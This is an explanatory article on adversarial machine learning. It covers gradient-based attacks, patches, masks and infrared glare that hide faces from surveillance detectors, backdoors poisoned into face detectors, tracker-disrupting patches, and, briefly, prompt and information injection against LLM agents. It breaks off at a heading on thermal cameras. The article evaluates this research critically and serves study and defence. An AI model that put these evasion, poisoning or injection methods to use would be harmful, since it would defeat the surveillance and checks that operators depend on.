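# How Manipulated Inputs to AI Models Cause Physical and Business Harm: Face Detection, Stock Prediction, Translation and Dynamic Pricing

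## What is an adversarial input, and how does a model's error become a loss?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or fabricated to make a machine-learning model give an output its operator does not want. It may be a photograph, a sentence, a stream of stock-exchange orders or a burst of hotel bookings. Researchers mostly call it an adversarial example, a term that Szegedy and colleagues coined for images that a neural network misclassified after changes too small for a person to notice. The practice is older than the term. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the earliest known work to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that such inputs could fool the simple classifiers inside spam filters.

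A model's wrong output causes harm only when a person or another system relies on it, and this happens differently in each of four uses of AI. A surveillance camera with face detection marks the faces in its picture, and a person can wear or carry something that makes the detector miss theirs. A stock-prediction model forecasts prices from market data and news, so false orders or headlines can lead to bad trades. Translation systems convert text into another language, and text-analysis systems give it a label such as "positive" or "negative". Small changes in wording can make either result wrong. Dynamic pricing systems automatically adjust prices to demand, supply or competitors' prices, and buyers, suppliers and rivals can try to fake those signals.

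### How an attacker finds the change

A model receives its input as a list of numbers, $x$. In a colour photograph each number is the brightness of one colour at one pixel. During training, an algorithm sets the model's parameters, $\theta$, so as to make a quantity called the loss, $L$, small. The loss grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer, $y$. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and works on the input instead, looking for the change $d$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

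$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)$$

The condition under "max" means that no number in $x$ may change by more than a set limit, $\varepsilon$. The change $d$ is called the perturbation. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this formula to describe earlier attacks as different ways of solving the same problem. The formula also leads to a defence called adversarial training, which means training the model on the worst perturbations the search can find. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have held up, though it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unmanipulated inputs.

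The quickest solution takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each input number the direction in which the loss rises, and then move every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$d = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving any number that has passed the limit back to it. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small test images, and the final losses were close together, so an attacker who has the gradient apparently needs little luck in choosing where to start.

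Small changes to an input can have a large effect when they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, and every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker might change each number by 0.007, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. When each change has the same sign as its weight, it adds 0.00007 to the output, and together the changes add about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the output by only about 0.03. The attacker's advantage comes from coordinating the changes, and it grows with the size of the input.

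Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is generous, although people can still read digits altered by that much. The researchers argued that deep neural networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input.

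That last step is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. If the explanation were right, an unmodified input and its adversarial version would lie in the same linear region of the network, where the output changes at a constant rate. They lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This is evidence against the explanation, but the attack can still work because it only needs a gradient that points in a useful direction. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible cause, that models rely on features that don't match human perception. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models but only an intuition for deep networks, where the cause is still an open question.

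The limit $\varepsilon$ is also harder to apply outside digital images. Mądry and colleagues treat the set of allowed perturbations as a description of the attacker's power, which differs between media. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by 0.007, and a text attack normally has to preserve the meaning for human readers. A false order on an exchange costs money, or at least carries the risk that somebody fills it. A patterned jacket can be as conspicuous as the wearer likes, as long as no guard objects. A fabricated news story has no genuine original from which to measure a distance. Vassilev and colleagues report that when researchers applied image-style attacks to network-security data, they got inputs that could not exist in practice. Outside images, it is therefore more useful to ask which of the inputs an attacker can actually supply would make the model most wrong.

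### What the attacker controls and knows

Evasion attacks manipulate the inputs a finished model receives in use, while poisoning attacks manipulate the data used to train or update it. Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, consider poisoning easy wherever that data comes from untrusted sources. In systems that keep learning, the same attack can do both. A burst of fake bookings can change a hotel's price today (evasion) and, if it stays in the sales history, distort next month's demand forecast (poisoning).

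A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient directly, while a black-box attacker doesn't know them. Vassilev and colleagues describe white-box attacks as a test against the worst case and black-box attacks as more practical, with grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. A black-box attacker who can query the model may estimate the gradient from how its confidence scores change or, if it returns only a final label, may search along the boundary between labels. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which are easy to send to a public translation service. Querying helps much less against a trading firm's private model, whose outputs outsiders can't see.

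An attacker who can't query the target model can still use transfer, the tendency of an input built to fool one model to fool another as well. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks it as a white box, and uses the result on the real target. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the necessary information is fairly easy to get, because the best classifiers tend to share well-known architectures and a standard loss. How well transfer works depends on how closely the substitute matches the target. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) cites a case in which images built on one network fooled a different network 68% of the time when both had trained on the same pictures. The rate fell below 40% when the target had trained on a variant of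 that collection.

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools a model on many different inputs, including inputs the attacker has not seen. The attacker computes it from a sample of inputs, so they can prepare it in advance without knowing the exact video frame or price series the model will receive. A physical attack changes objects, clothing or light in front of a sensor instead of editing the digital file, so the change has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and lighting vary.

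Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that needs no gradient. Someone places text in the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. The text may come directly from a user or from a web page or document that the system retrieves. The danger is greater with large language model (LLM) agents, systems in which a language model reads information and takes actions such as placing orders or setting prices. These agents are also vulnerable to information injection, in which the agent accepts false or slanted content as evidence. Because this content contains no instruction, a filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect it.

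Studies usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the study counts. Definitions of that error vary widely. A study may accept any wrong label as a success, or only the label the attacker chose in advance, which is harder to produce. Studies also differ in what they count as one attempt. If a pattern hides a face in 90% of video frames, its success rate per frame is 90%. The same attack may still fail on every visit, because the remaining frames show the face and a guard may need only one. A success rate therefore means little without its definition, and it does not by itself measure loss.

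### From a wrong output to a loss

Propagation is the process in which a model's error affects a decision, the decision has a physical or financial consequence, and the effects sometimes spread to other systems. It has five steps.

1. The manipulated input reaches the model. A camera has to capture the pattern at a usable size, a news feed has to carry the false story, an exchange has to accept the order.
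2. The model errs. An attack success rate normally describes this step and no other.
3. A rule or a person acts on the output. A program sells shares, or a guard who gets no alert stays seated.
4. A physical or financial consequence follows, such as an undetected entry or a sale below cost.
5. Other systems react. Rival pricing programs match the cut, or other traders sell because the price is falling.

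A chain can break at any step. Two real cases in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues show the difference that step 3 makes. Several US state agencies used face recognition from the company ID.me to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefit. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In 2022, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud scheme. None of this required computing a gradient. The system's output served as proof of identity, so one wrong match made a claim for money possible.

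The other case concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. The detector sent pages to human analysts when its model was uncertain, so a person reviewed them before any automatic decision. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, most of them made with simple tricks like cropping and blurring. The sample includes only pages the model was unsure about, so it doesn't show how many others fooled the model outright and never reached an analyst.

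An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose that a manipulated input reaches the model 20% of the time, fools it 90% of the time, and that the operator's system acts on the error unchecked 50% of the time. If every unchecked action does harm, the share of attempts that cause harm is

$$0.20 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 = 0.09,$$

or 9%. A paper on this attack could truthfully report a success rate of 90%. Perfecting the attack on the model, from 90% to 100%, would raise the harm only to 10%, while doubling the chance of delivery would double it to 18%. The attacker can also try again. With ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 61%.

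The multiplication is valid only if each rate is conditional on the step before:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{err} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{reach, err})$$

So the 90% has to be the rate among inputs that arrived, in the state in which they arrived. If researchers measured it on clean digital files, and a camera's blur reduces it to 30%, the answer drops from 9% to 3%. The 50% is also easy to get wrong. Staff may check half of all outputs, but if they pick the odd-looking ones, and the attack produces odd-looking outputs, far fewer than half of the errors will go unchecked. The 9% also does not measure severity, which is how bad the consequence is.

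### Errors that pass through an agent

Radanliev and colleagues have tried to build a general framework for how vulnerabilities spread through agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals with little human intervention. They divide such a system into a perceptual layer that takes in observations, a cognitive layer that estimates the state of the world and the value of different options, and an executive layer that carries out decisions. In their account, vulnerabilities pass from perception to policy (the rule by which the system chooses what to do) and then to actuation (the action itself). No single defence covers all three layers.

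The most useful part of the framework is that it accounts for feedback. An agent's action changes what it observes next, and its memory carries old errors forward, so a series of slight misreadings can lead to a bad action even if none of them would look alarming alone. Once earlier attempts have changed the agent's picture of the world, the rates for the next attempt also change, so the single product calculated above does not describe the whole attack.

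The paper's own experiments cover only step 2, and their results are textbook ones. Radanliev and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method against MobileNetV2, a standard image classifier, on one photograph of a Labrador, and a limit of 0.1 was enough to change the label. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The network was right on 99.2% of unaltered test images, and the attack forced the chosen wrong digit every time. Neither classifier was connected to a policy or an actuator, so the experiments did not test the passage from perception to action. The paper's remaining performance figures come from earlier studies.

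The abstract presents propagation as a result, but the body of the paper treats risks at the cognitive and executive layers as hypotheses that follow from how agents are built, and notes that the field lacks standard benchmarks for testing them. The paper's only remark about pricing is that a single successful attack on a pricing engine can cause substantial financial loss. This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper supports it.

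## How can a face be hidden from a surveillance detector?

Camera surveillance involves three tasks that fail separately. Face detection determines whether and where a picture contains a face. Face recognition identifies whose face the detector has found. Person detection looks for whole bodies and doesn't need a visible face, so it can still set off an alarm when the face detector misses someone. A printed shirt that defeats person detection may still leave the wearer's face visible to a separate face detector.

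Recognition also depends on detection. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which the detector passes on a box around each face and the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth corners. An alignment module uses those points to turn and stretch the face into a standard position, and later models check that it is a live face and compare it with a database. A face that the detector misses never reaches these steps. Attacks on recognition, however, generally rely on a working detector. *On adversarial patches* (2019) tailored printed patches to a given person to fool the recognition model ArcFace, and used a face detector to find and align the patched face before recognition. Fooling ArcFace this way is therefore not evidence that a patch can hide a face from a detector.

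Papers define "dodging" differently, so a "dodging" result may have nothing to do with a face detector. In *Face and Object De-detection*, Altini and Pitas call an attack "vanishing" if the detector finds no face and "dodging" if a system mistakes the face for someone else's. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a paper on face recognition, describes dodging as avoiding detection.

### Every box has to fail

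A modern face detector starts with a dense set of preset boxes, called anchors, of various sizes and positions across the picture. Le Roux and colleagues used RetinaFace, a widely known detector that processes the whole picture in one pass. In their set-up, a picture of 640 by 640 pixels has 16,800 anchors, and the network outputs 15 numbers for each. One is a confidence score for whether the box contains a face, four correct the box's position and size, and ten give the coordinates of five facial landmarks. The program then discards boxes with confidence scores below a threshold. Many of the remaining boxes lie over the same face, so the last step, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

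The user sees one box per face, but there may have been dozens of good candidates behind it. If an attacker spoils only the winning box, the next best one takes its place. To hide the face, the attacker needs

$$\max_{i \in B}\; s_i(x+d) < \tau,$$

where $B$ is the set of boxes that cover the face, $s_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $x+d$ is the manipulated picture and $\tau$ is the threshold. An image classifier is an easier target because it gives only one answer per picture.

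Redundant boxes could make a face much harder to hide. Suppose 40 boxes cover a face well enough to count, and a perturbation has a 95% chance of pushing each one below the threshold. If the boxes failed independently, all 40 would fail only 13% of the time ($0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$). In reality, the boxes overlap and share most of their pixels, so they tend to fail together, which makes the attack feasible.

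The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower the detector's confidence score to hide a face. At 0.99, a slight drop is enough, while at 0.5 the score must fall much further. An operator can lower the threshold to catch more hidden faces, but this also causes more false alarms.

### Changing the pixels

Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, attacked a face detector built on Faster R-CNN, a two-stage design in which one network proposes regions and another classifies them. Instead of searching for a new perturbation for each photograph, they trained a further network, the generator, to produce one in a single pass. Its training minimised

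$$\lVert d \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; z_i^{\text{face}} - z_i^{\text{background}}\big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation $d$ small. The sum adds a penalty for each of the $N$ proposed regions that still scores higher as a face than as background, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would penalise the attack for succeeding. This is presumably a misprint.)

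The test used 600 photographs from a standard collection, cropped around the face, half taken indoors and half outdoors. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector found 597 faces in the original pictures and 3 in the altered ones, which looked almost the same to a person. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the second count only to 8. The generator took 1.21 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with more than 6,300 seconds for the Carlini–Wagner method. The generator required access to the detector only during training.

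JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, weakened the attack somewhat. At a typical quality of 75%, the detector found 5% of the faces, up from 0.5%, and at very low quality it found most of them.

To get past a surveillance camera with this method, though, an attacker has to change the digital picture after the camera takes it and before the detector receives it. Someone with that much access could cut the feed or replay old footage, so they would have little need for a generator network.

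### One patch for many faces

A visible patch is closer to something a person could wear. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that would work on any face. They used WIDER FACE, a dataset of 32,203 images with 393,703 marked faces, and a detector that places anchor boxes of four sizes at every fourth pixel. A 640 by 640 pixel image would have 102,400 of these boxes.

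The patch was a square with sides half the size of the face, so it covered about a quarter of the face's box. Yang and colleagues pasted it digitally on the upper part of every face. They adjusted the patch, but not the detector, to lower the detector's confidence in every box that closely matched a real face. They then tested the patch on images they had not used to adjust it.

Their results are given as recall, the percentage of real faces that the detector finds, and precision, the percentage of its reported faces that are real. The figures below are for the collection's "easy" faces at a threshold of 0.99.

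| Pasted on the upper face | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary photographs of faces (three tried) | 30.2–39.5% | 51.8–98.4% |
| Optimised patch, first method | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised patch, improved method | 20.6% | 98.2% |

The first method seems to have hidden nearly everyone, but the detector's precision was as low as its recall because it reported the patches themselves as faces. The optimised patches had come to resemble faces, whatever picture the process started from. The method therefore fails someone who wants to pass unnoticed, since the detector still marks a face on their forehead. Yang and colleagues changed the method to target boxes that still score above 0.5 and overlap either the real face or the patch, so that it suppresses both. The detector still detected about a fifth of the easy faces, but it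 reported almost no false ones.

The row for random noise serves as a control. Merely covering part of the face with noise lowered the detector's recall by 18.5 percentage points, about a third of the 52.8-point drop caused by the improved patch. The row for photographs shows that pasting an ordinary face on a real one cut recall roughly in half, although the paper claims that this does not significantly reduce recall.

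The patch becomes much less effective as it shrinks. When Yang and colleagues reduced the improved patch to 90% of its size, the detector's recall rose to 35.4%. At 70%, recall was 55.9%, so the patch worked no better than full-sized random noise.

They also tested whether patches made with the first method against other detectors would work on the original one. Patches built against two other designs, SSD and RetinaNet, reduced the original detector's recall to 29.9% and 28.7%. The most effective ordinary face photograph reduced it to 30.2%, so these patches may have worked largely because they looked like faces. A patch built against Faster R-CNN was far more effective, reducing recall to 3.8%. But that version of Faster R-CNN contained the original detector as its first stage, so this was a weak test against an unknown model.

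The strict threshold of 0.99 also helps the attacker. Even without a patch, the detector found only 22.5% of faces at that threshold across the whole collection, which includes many tiny faces. An operator who wanted to avoid missing faces would probably choose a lower threshold, and the detector would then find some of the "hidden" faces.

### What a camera does to a printed pattern

Yang and colleagues never printed their patches. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) explains why digital attacks usually fail in the physical world. Printing loses fine detail. Lighting changes unpredictably, and cameras differ in resolution, colour depth and lens. The wearer turns, walks and bends, and several cameras may film the wearer at once from different positions.

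Of the things that weaken a patch, distance has the most predictable effect. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view captures a strip 4 metres wide at a distance of 2 metres. A face 16 centimetres wide then spans about 77 pixels, and a patch half that width spans about 38. At 8 metres the face spans 19 pixels and the patch fewer than 10. If the patch consists of 100 by 100 printed dots, each pixel averages about a hundred of them, and any pattern finer than a pixel blurs into a uniform tone. Yang and colleagues note that modern detectors can find faces only 6 pixels wide. With this camera, a face appears that small at about 25 metres, where the patch is 3 pixels wide. As the wearer moves away, the patch can therefore stop working long before the face becomes too small to detect.

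*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) examines this colour mixing in person detection. The mixing also occurs in software, because most systems resize a picture before analysing it. Viewing the pattern from an angle squeezes it in one direction, and a curved cheek bends it. Lighting changes the colours, and a printer cannot reproduce all of them.

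The usual remedy is to build these disturbances into the search for the pattern. Researchers call it expectation over transformation. At each step the program pastes the current patch onto many photographs of people, and randomly turns, resizes, brightens, darkens and blurs it. It then adjusts the patch so that it works well on average:

$$\min_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_{i}\, s_i\big(t(x,p)\big)\Big] + \alpha\, TV(p) + \beta\, NP(p)$$

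Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph, and $t$ one random combination of transformations. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the highest confidence that any box still reaches, averaged over photographs and transformations. $TV$, the total variation, grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth areas that survive printing and distance. $NP$, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much attack strength the attacker gives up for robustness. A pattern that must work from many angles is normally weaker at any single angle than one made only for that angle.

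Bagley and colleagues added another constraint by having their program repeatedly group the pixels into sharp-edged, single-colour blocks during the search. The program adjusts the shapes and colours of the blocks together. Large blocks keep their structure when the picture shrinks. Using more, smaller blocks makes the attack stronger up close but less robust.

### A printed patch against a face detector

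Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, applied these ideas to a face detector that works from a camera feed. MTCNN was popular at the time, partly because it was fast. It runs three small networks in sequence. The first scans shrunken copies of the picture for possible faces, the second filters these candidates, and the third refines them and locates facial landmarks.

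This design should resist small patterns because the first network processes windows of only 12 by 12 pixels. In the copy of the image where a face fills the window, a patch on the cheek covers a few pixels. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues attacked only that first network. If it passes nothing on, the later networks have no input, so an attacker doesn't have to fool all three.

The researchers printed patches on an ordinary black-and-white printer and tried them on a surgical mask and directly on the cheeks. To learn how a flat print would bend on a particular face, they photographed the wearer with a printed grid in the same place and calculated how the grid had warped. A program then added candidate patches to photographs with different head positions and brightness, and adjusted the patches to lower the face score at the three image sizes that mattered most for detection. It also penalised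 sharp transitions and, for the mask, large amounts of black, which would have looked odd.

For the test they filmed the wearer close up, at medium range and far away. The paper does not give the distances in metres or the number of wearers. They counted each video frame in which the detector missed the face as a success, and averaged the results over 1,000 frames for each detector setting. In both arrangements the miss rate was much higher with the patches than without. The paper gives these rates only in a chart.

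The experiment shows that a printed object can hide a face from a real detector, but the conditions favoured the attackers, who had access to the detector's internals. They also fitted the patches to the people in the training photographs, and warn that these patches do not work well on anyone else. The thousand frames amount to about half a minute of video at 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they are weaker evidence than a thousand separate images would be.

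### Masks, make-up and light

Since the COVID-19 pandemic, a face mask has been an inconspicuous place to put an adversarial pattern. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity in images, describes a method called Adversarial Mask that prints a universal perturbation on fabric and shapes it to the contours of the face. Another method, SASMask, optimises the mask's style so that a recognition system mistakes the wearer for a chosen person, while keeping the design natural-looking. Both methods target recognition, so a detector may well still find the masked face easily.

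The same goes for realistic three-dimensional masks. Nguyen and colleagues mention a $200 mask of the artist Leo Selvaggio's face. It can hide the wearer's identity, but it still shows the camera a complete face, so there is no reason to expect a face detector to miss it.

Make-up worked better against older detectors. The Viola–Jones method, the first practical one, relied on hand-designed comparisons between light and dark areas, such as the eyes and the cheeks, and bold make-up can reverse that contrast. Modern networks learn many more features from many more faces, and Nguyen and colleagues judge that disguises designed by hand usually defeat only simple algorithms. A program can also optimise the make-up, but according to *Adversarial Camouflage*, researchers have mostly used this approach to impersonate someone else. One such method needs photographs of both the wearer and the person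 being impersonated, and a new calculation for every user.

Light can change a face without touching it. A wearable projector can throw another face or a pattern onto the wearer's own, and LED glasses can add glare around the eyes. Infrared works on the same principle as other glare, with the difference that people nearby do not see it. Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light unless a filter blocks it, and many surveillance cameras move that filter aside at night to see better in the dark. A strong source close to the face can then wash out the features that the detector needs. In daylight, with the filter in place, little of the light gets through. The glare is also plainly visible on the monitor, so a guard who is watching may become suspicious just because the detector has failed. (Thermal cameras, which measure body heat, are a different matter.)

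*Adversarial Camouflage* concludes that physical attacks on face recognition have become more robust and transfer better to other models, but often still require special fabrication, equipment or a calculation for a specific identity. Attacks on face detection, which researchers have tested far less, would probably have similar requirements.

### Face detectors since 2025: planted backdoors

Few studies since 2025 have tested whether a printed or worn item can hide a face from a current face detector. Most recent physical experiments concern face recognition or person detection. The most detailed new work on face detectors, by Le Roux and colleagues, examines backdoors instead.

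A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by poisoning its training data. The attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and falsifies their labels. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The attacker needs access to the data or the training process, but not to the camera. Such access is realistic when a company buys its data or training from outside.

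Le Roux and colleagues trained RetinaFace detectors on WIDER FACE with two underlying networks and tested them on CelebA photographs of 500 people. In their face generation attack, the detector is trained to report the trigger as a face. They measured the attack's success by the detector's average precision in finding triggers. This was 95.5% for one network and 96.7% for the other when 5% of the training images were poisoned and the trigger was a faint, noisy square covering 5% of the picture.

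A landmark shift attack leaves the box around the face in place but rotates the reported eyes, nose and mouth by 30 degrees. The attack counted as successful when the predicted landmarks were closer to the false positions than to the true ones. At the same poisoning rate, the best patch-triggered models reached success rates of 98.8% and 99.0%. This attack is harder to plant, and with only 1% of the images poisoned it failed in every configuration but one, which reached 58.1%.

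An ordinary acceptance test would not reveal the backdoor. On clean images, a typical backdoored detector had an average precision of 98.4%, compared with 98.2% for the detector without a backdoor.

The researchers also printed triggers on white paper and held them in front of a camera. False faces appeared consistently, but the shift attack was unreliable because the landmarks flickered between their true and false positions. The demonstration did not include a count of trials or a range of distances.

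The researchers then fed the detectors' output to an anti-spoofing model, which is supposed to reject photographs and other fakes. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the model wrongly accepted up to 71.4% of cases under the face generation attack and up to 97.6% under the landmark shift attack. Both maximums came from a diffuse wave pattern, while the rates with the square patch were between 33% and 59%. The paper gives no acceptance rate for a detector without the backdoor, so it is hard to tell how much of the error the backdoor caused.

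Neither attack makes a face disappear. False faces could overwhelm an operator with alarms, and a rotated face might be harder to recognise, but the study did not test either effect. The nearest precedent for hiding a face is BadDet, a 2022 study that planted backdoors in general object detectors so that they missed objects when a trigger was present. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) extended the false-face and landmark attacks to complete recognition systems. Across 20 configurations and 15 attack scenarios, they found that a single backdoored model can be enough to compromise the whole system. However, their attackers wanted to be taken for someone else, and the paper explicitly excludes evasion. It is not yet known whether a backdoor can reliably hide faces from a modern face detector, although the success with general objects suggests that it can.

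As a defence, the backdoor study recommends running a second, independently trained detector and comparing the results. A face that only one detector reports is suspicious. Simple geometric checks also help, since the eyes should be above the nose and the mouth below it. The second detector could also work against printed patches, because the attacker would have to suppress every box in both models. In transfer tests by Yang and colleagues, patches lost most of their strength only against detectors with substantially different designs.

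### What tests on person detectors add

The better recent physical experiments are on person detection. They show how printed patterns behave in front of current cameras, but not that a face can be hidden.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of driving, includes a good control. A pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on the chest while a phone filmed from inside an approaching car. With a blank sheet, the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found the person with a confidence above 0.9. With the printed pattern, it missed them continuously for more than two seconds, from under 4 metres away until the point of collision. So the pattern caused the miss, not the sheet covering the chest. Yang and colleagues used a random-noise patch as the same kind of control for faces, but the result was less clear because covering part of a face does hurt detection.

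*UV-Attack* (2025) filmed a pattern for about a minute each in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library, with success rates of 84%, 83% and 80% at a threshold of 0.5. The detector was Faster R-CNN, the model the pattern had been optimised against. Results against other models vary much more. *VFACamou* (2026) compared several methods on eight person detectors. Its own texture scored between 40% and 96% in a first group of tests and between 14% and 79% in a second. In the first group, an older patch, AdvYolo, scored 48% against YOLOv8 but only 0.12% against YOLOv9. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a building uses can't assume much from a high published rate.

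*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found its printed patch most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres, a range at which few surveillance cameras film people. Face patches are smaller, and one 8 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres spans as many pixels as the short side of an A4 sheet at about 4 metres. If resolution limits the attack, the distances reported for sheets worn on the chest would have to be divided by about 2.6 for a patch on the face.

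Such studies are hard to compare because people never pose the same way twice. Bagley and colleagues therefore show their patches on a screen that controls size and angle, next to life-size cardboard figures. This makes tests repeatable, and researchers could also use the same setup for face detectors. But a screen gives off its own light and has no creases, so it replaces only part of a test with printed cloth or paper.

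*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also tested defences physically, using photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch taken at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from many angles. The patches fooled the undefended detector under varied conditions. Two defences, LGS and NAPGuard, largely neutralised them. Another, PAD, had done well on digital images but here tended to mistake people for patches, which also spoiled the detector's results. The test used 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is about one for each combination of distance and light, without accounting for the different angles.

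## Do these attacks survive a real camera system?

A surveillance system in use usually receives many frames of the same person, often from several cameras, and a tracking program links the detections into a path. Some sites add thermal cameras or compare faces with a watchlist, and a person usually checks the alerts. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews the research with this whole system in mind. It sorts attacks by whether the error persists over time, which sensors it affects, what object carries the pattern, and the attacker's goal, which may be to hide, to flood the operator with false detections, or to make the system confuse one person with another.

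Dela Cruz and colleagues argue mainly that single frames can mislead in both directions. Hiding a person in one frame achieves little if the detector finds them in the next, while an attack that doesn't hide them can still do damage if the system loses track of who they are. They describe five stages of testing: digital pictures, short-range physical tests, changes of distance and camera, tracking over many frames, and combined visible and thermal sensing. Most papers cover only the early stages. The review contains no new experiments, and the three papers they call especially informative share a lead author, Jiahuan Long, so these papers are not independent confirmation of one another.

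### A hundred frames

Suppose a detector misses a face in 95% of frames, and the person is in view for 100 frames, or four seconds at 25 frames a second. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of a miss in every frame would be

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. An attack with a 95% success rate would fail on almost every visit.

Neighbouring frames are not independent, though. Someone who walks steadily towards a camera shows it the same patch at nearly the same angle and in nearly the same light. If each second's 25 frames succeed or fail together, the four seconds amount to four trials, and the chance of passing unseen is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. The success rate per frame is 95% whether or not the frames are independent. Few studies report how many complete passes went undetected, which is needed to distinguish the two cases.

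The alarm rate also depends on how many detections the system requires. To reduce false alarms, an operator might require three in a row. If frames are independent, a wearer detected in 5% of them would then set off the alarm on only about 1% of visits. But if each outcome lasts a full second, the rule makes no difference, because one second of detection spans 25 frames.

A second camera at a different angle helps the defender because both cameras are less likely to miss a face at the same time. A pattern that faces the first camera squarely may be side-on to the second, and turning it towards the second turns it away from the first.

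### Losing a person's identity

A tracker gives each person a number that should stay the same from frame to frame. ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, predicts where each tracked person's box should be in the next frame and compares that prediction with the detector's boxes. It measures the fit by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, then assigns the numbers to get the best overall fit.

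*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed patch designed to disrupt this matching. The patch makes the detector report a false person whose box overlaps the wearer's. If the tracker gives the wearer's number to the false box, it assigns the wearer a new number and treats them as a new arrival.

The program optimises the patch to lower the detector's confidence in the wearer's own box, increase the overlap between the false box and the true one, and keep the colours smooth enough to print. With patches pasted on half the boxes in MOT17, a set of street videos, the attack on ByteTrack caused 79.5% of the maximum number of identity switches under the researchers' formula. Without the overlap term, the figure was 7.2%, close to the 7.4% for an older patch made only to fool detectors. The patch was also trained on material from MOT17, which inflates the result. On MOT20,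 a set of crowded scenes not used in training, the figure was 53.9%.

The researchers then mounted printed patches on foam boards 50 centimetres wide. In one filmed example, the wearer's number changed within 30 frames. It did not change with plain white or black boards of the same size, or with an ordinary photograph, so the switch was caused by the pattern and not by the wearer being partly covered. Long and colleagues give no success rate for these physical tests. The patches worked only from 0.8 to 4.1 metres away, and generally within about 15 degrees of head-on.

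During this attack, a guard watching the screen would still see one person, but with two boxes. The attack could defeat a rule that relies on continuous identity, such as an alarm for anyone who stands in a doorway for more than a minute, because each identity switch would restart the timer. If the site also runs face recognition, a new face match could rejoin the broken track.

### Thermal cameras

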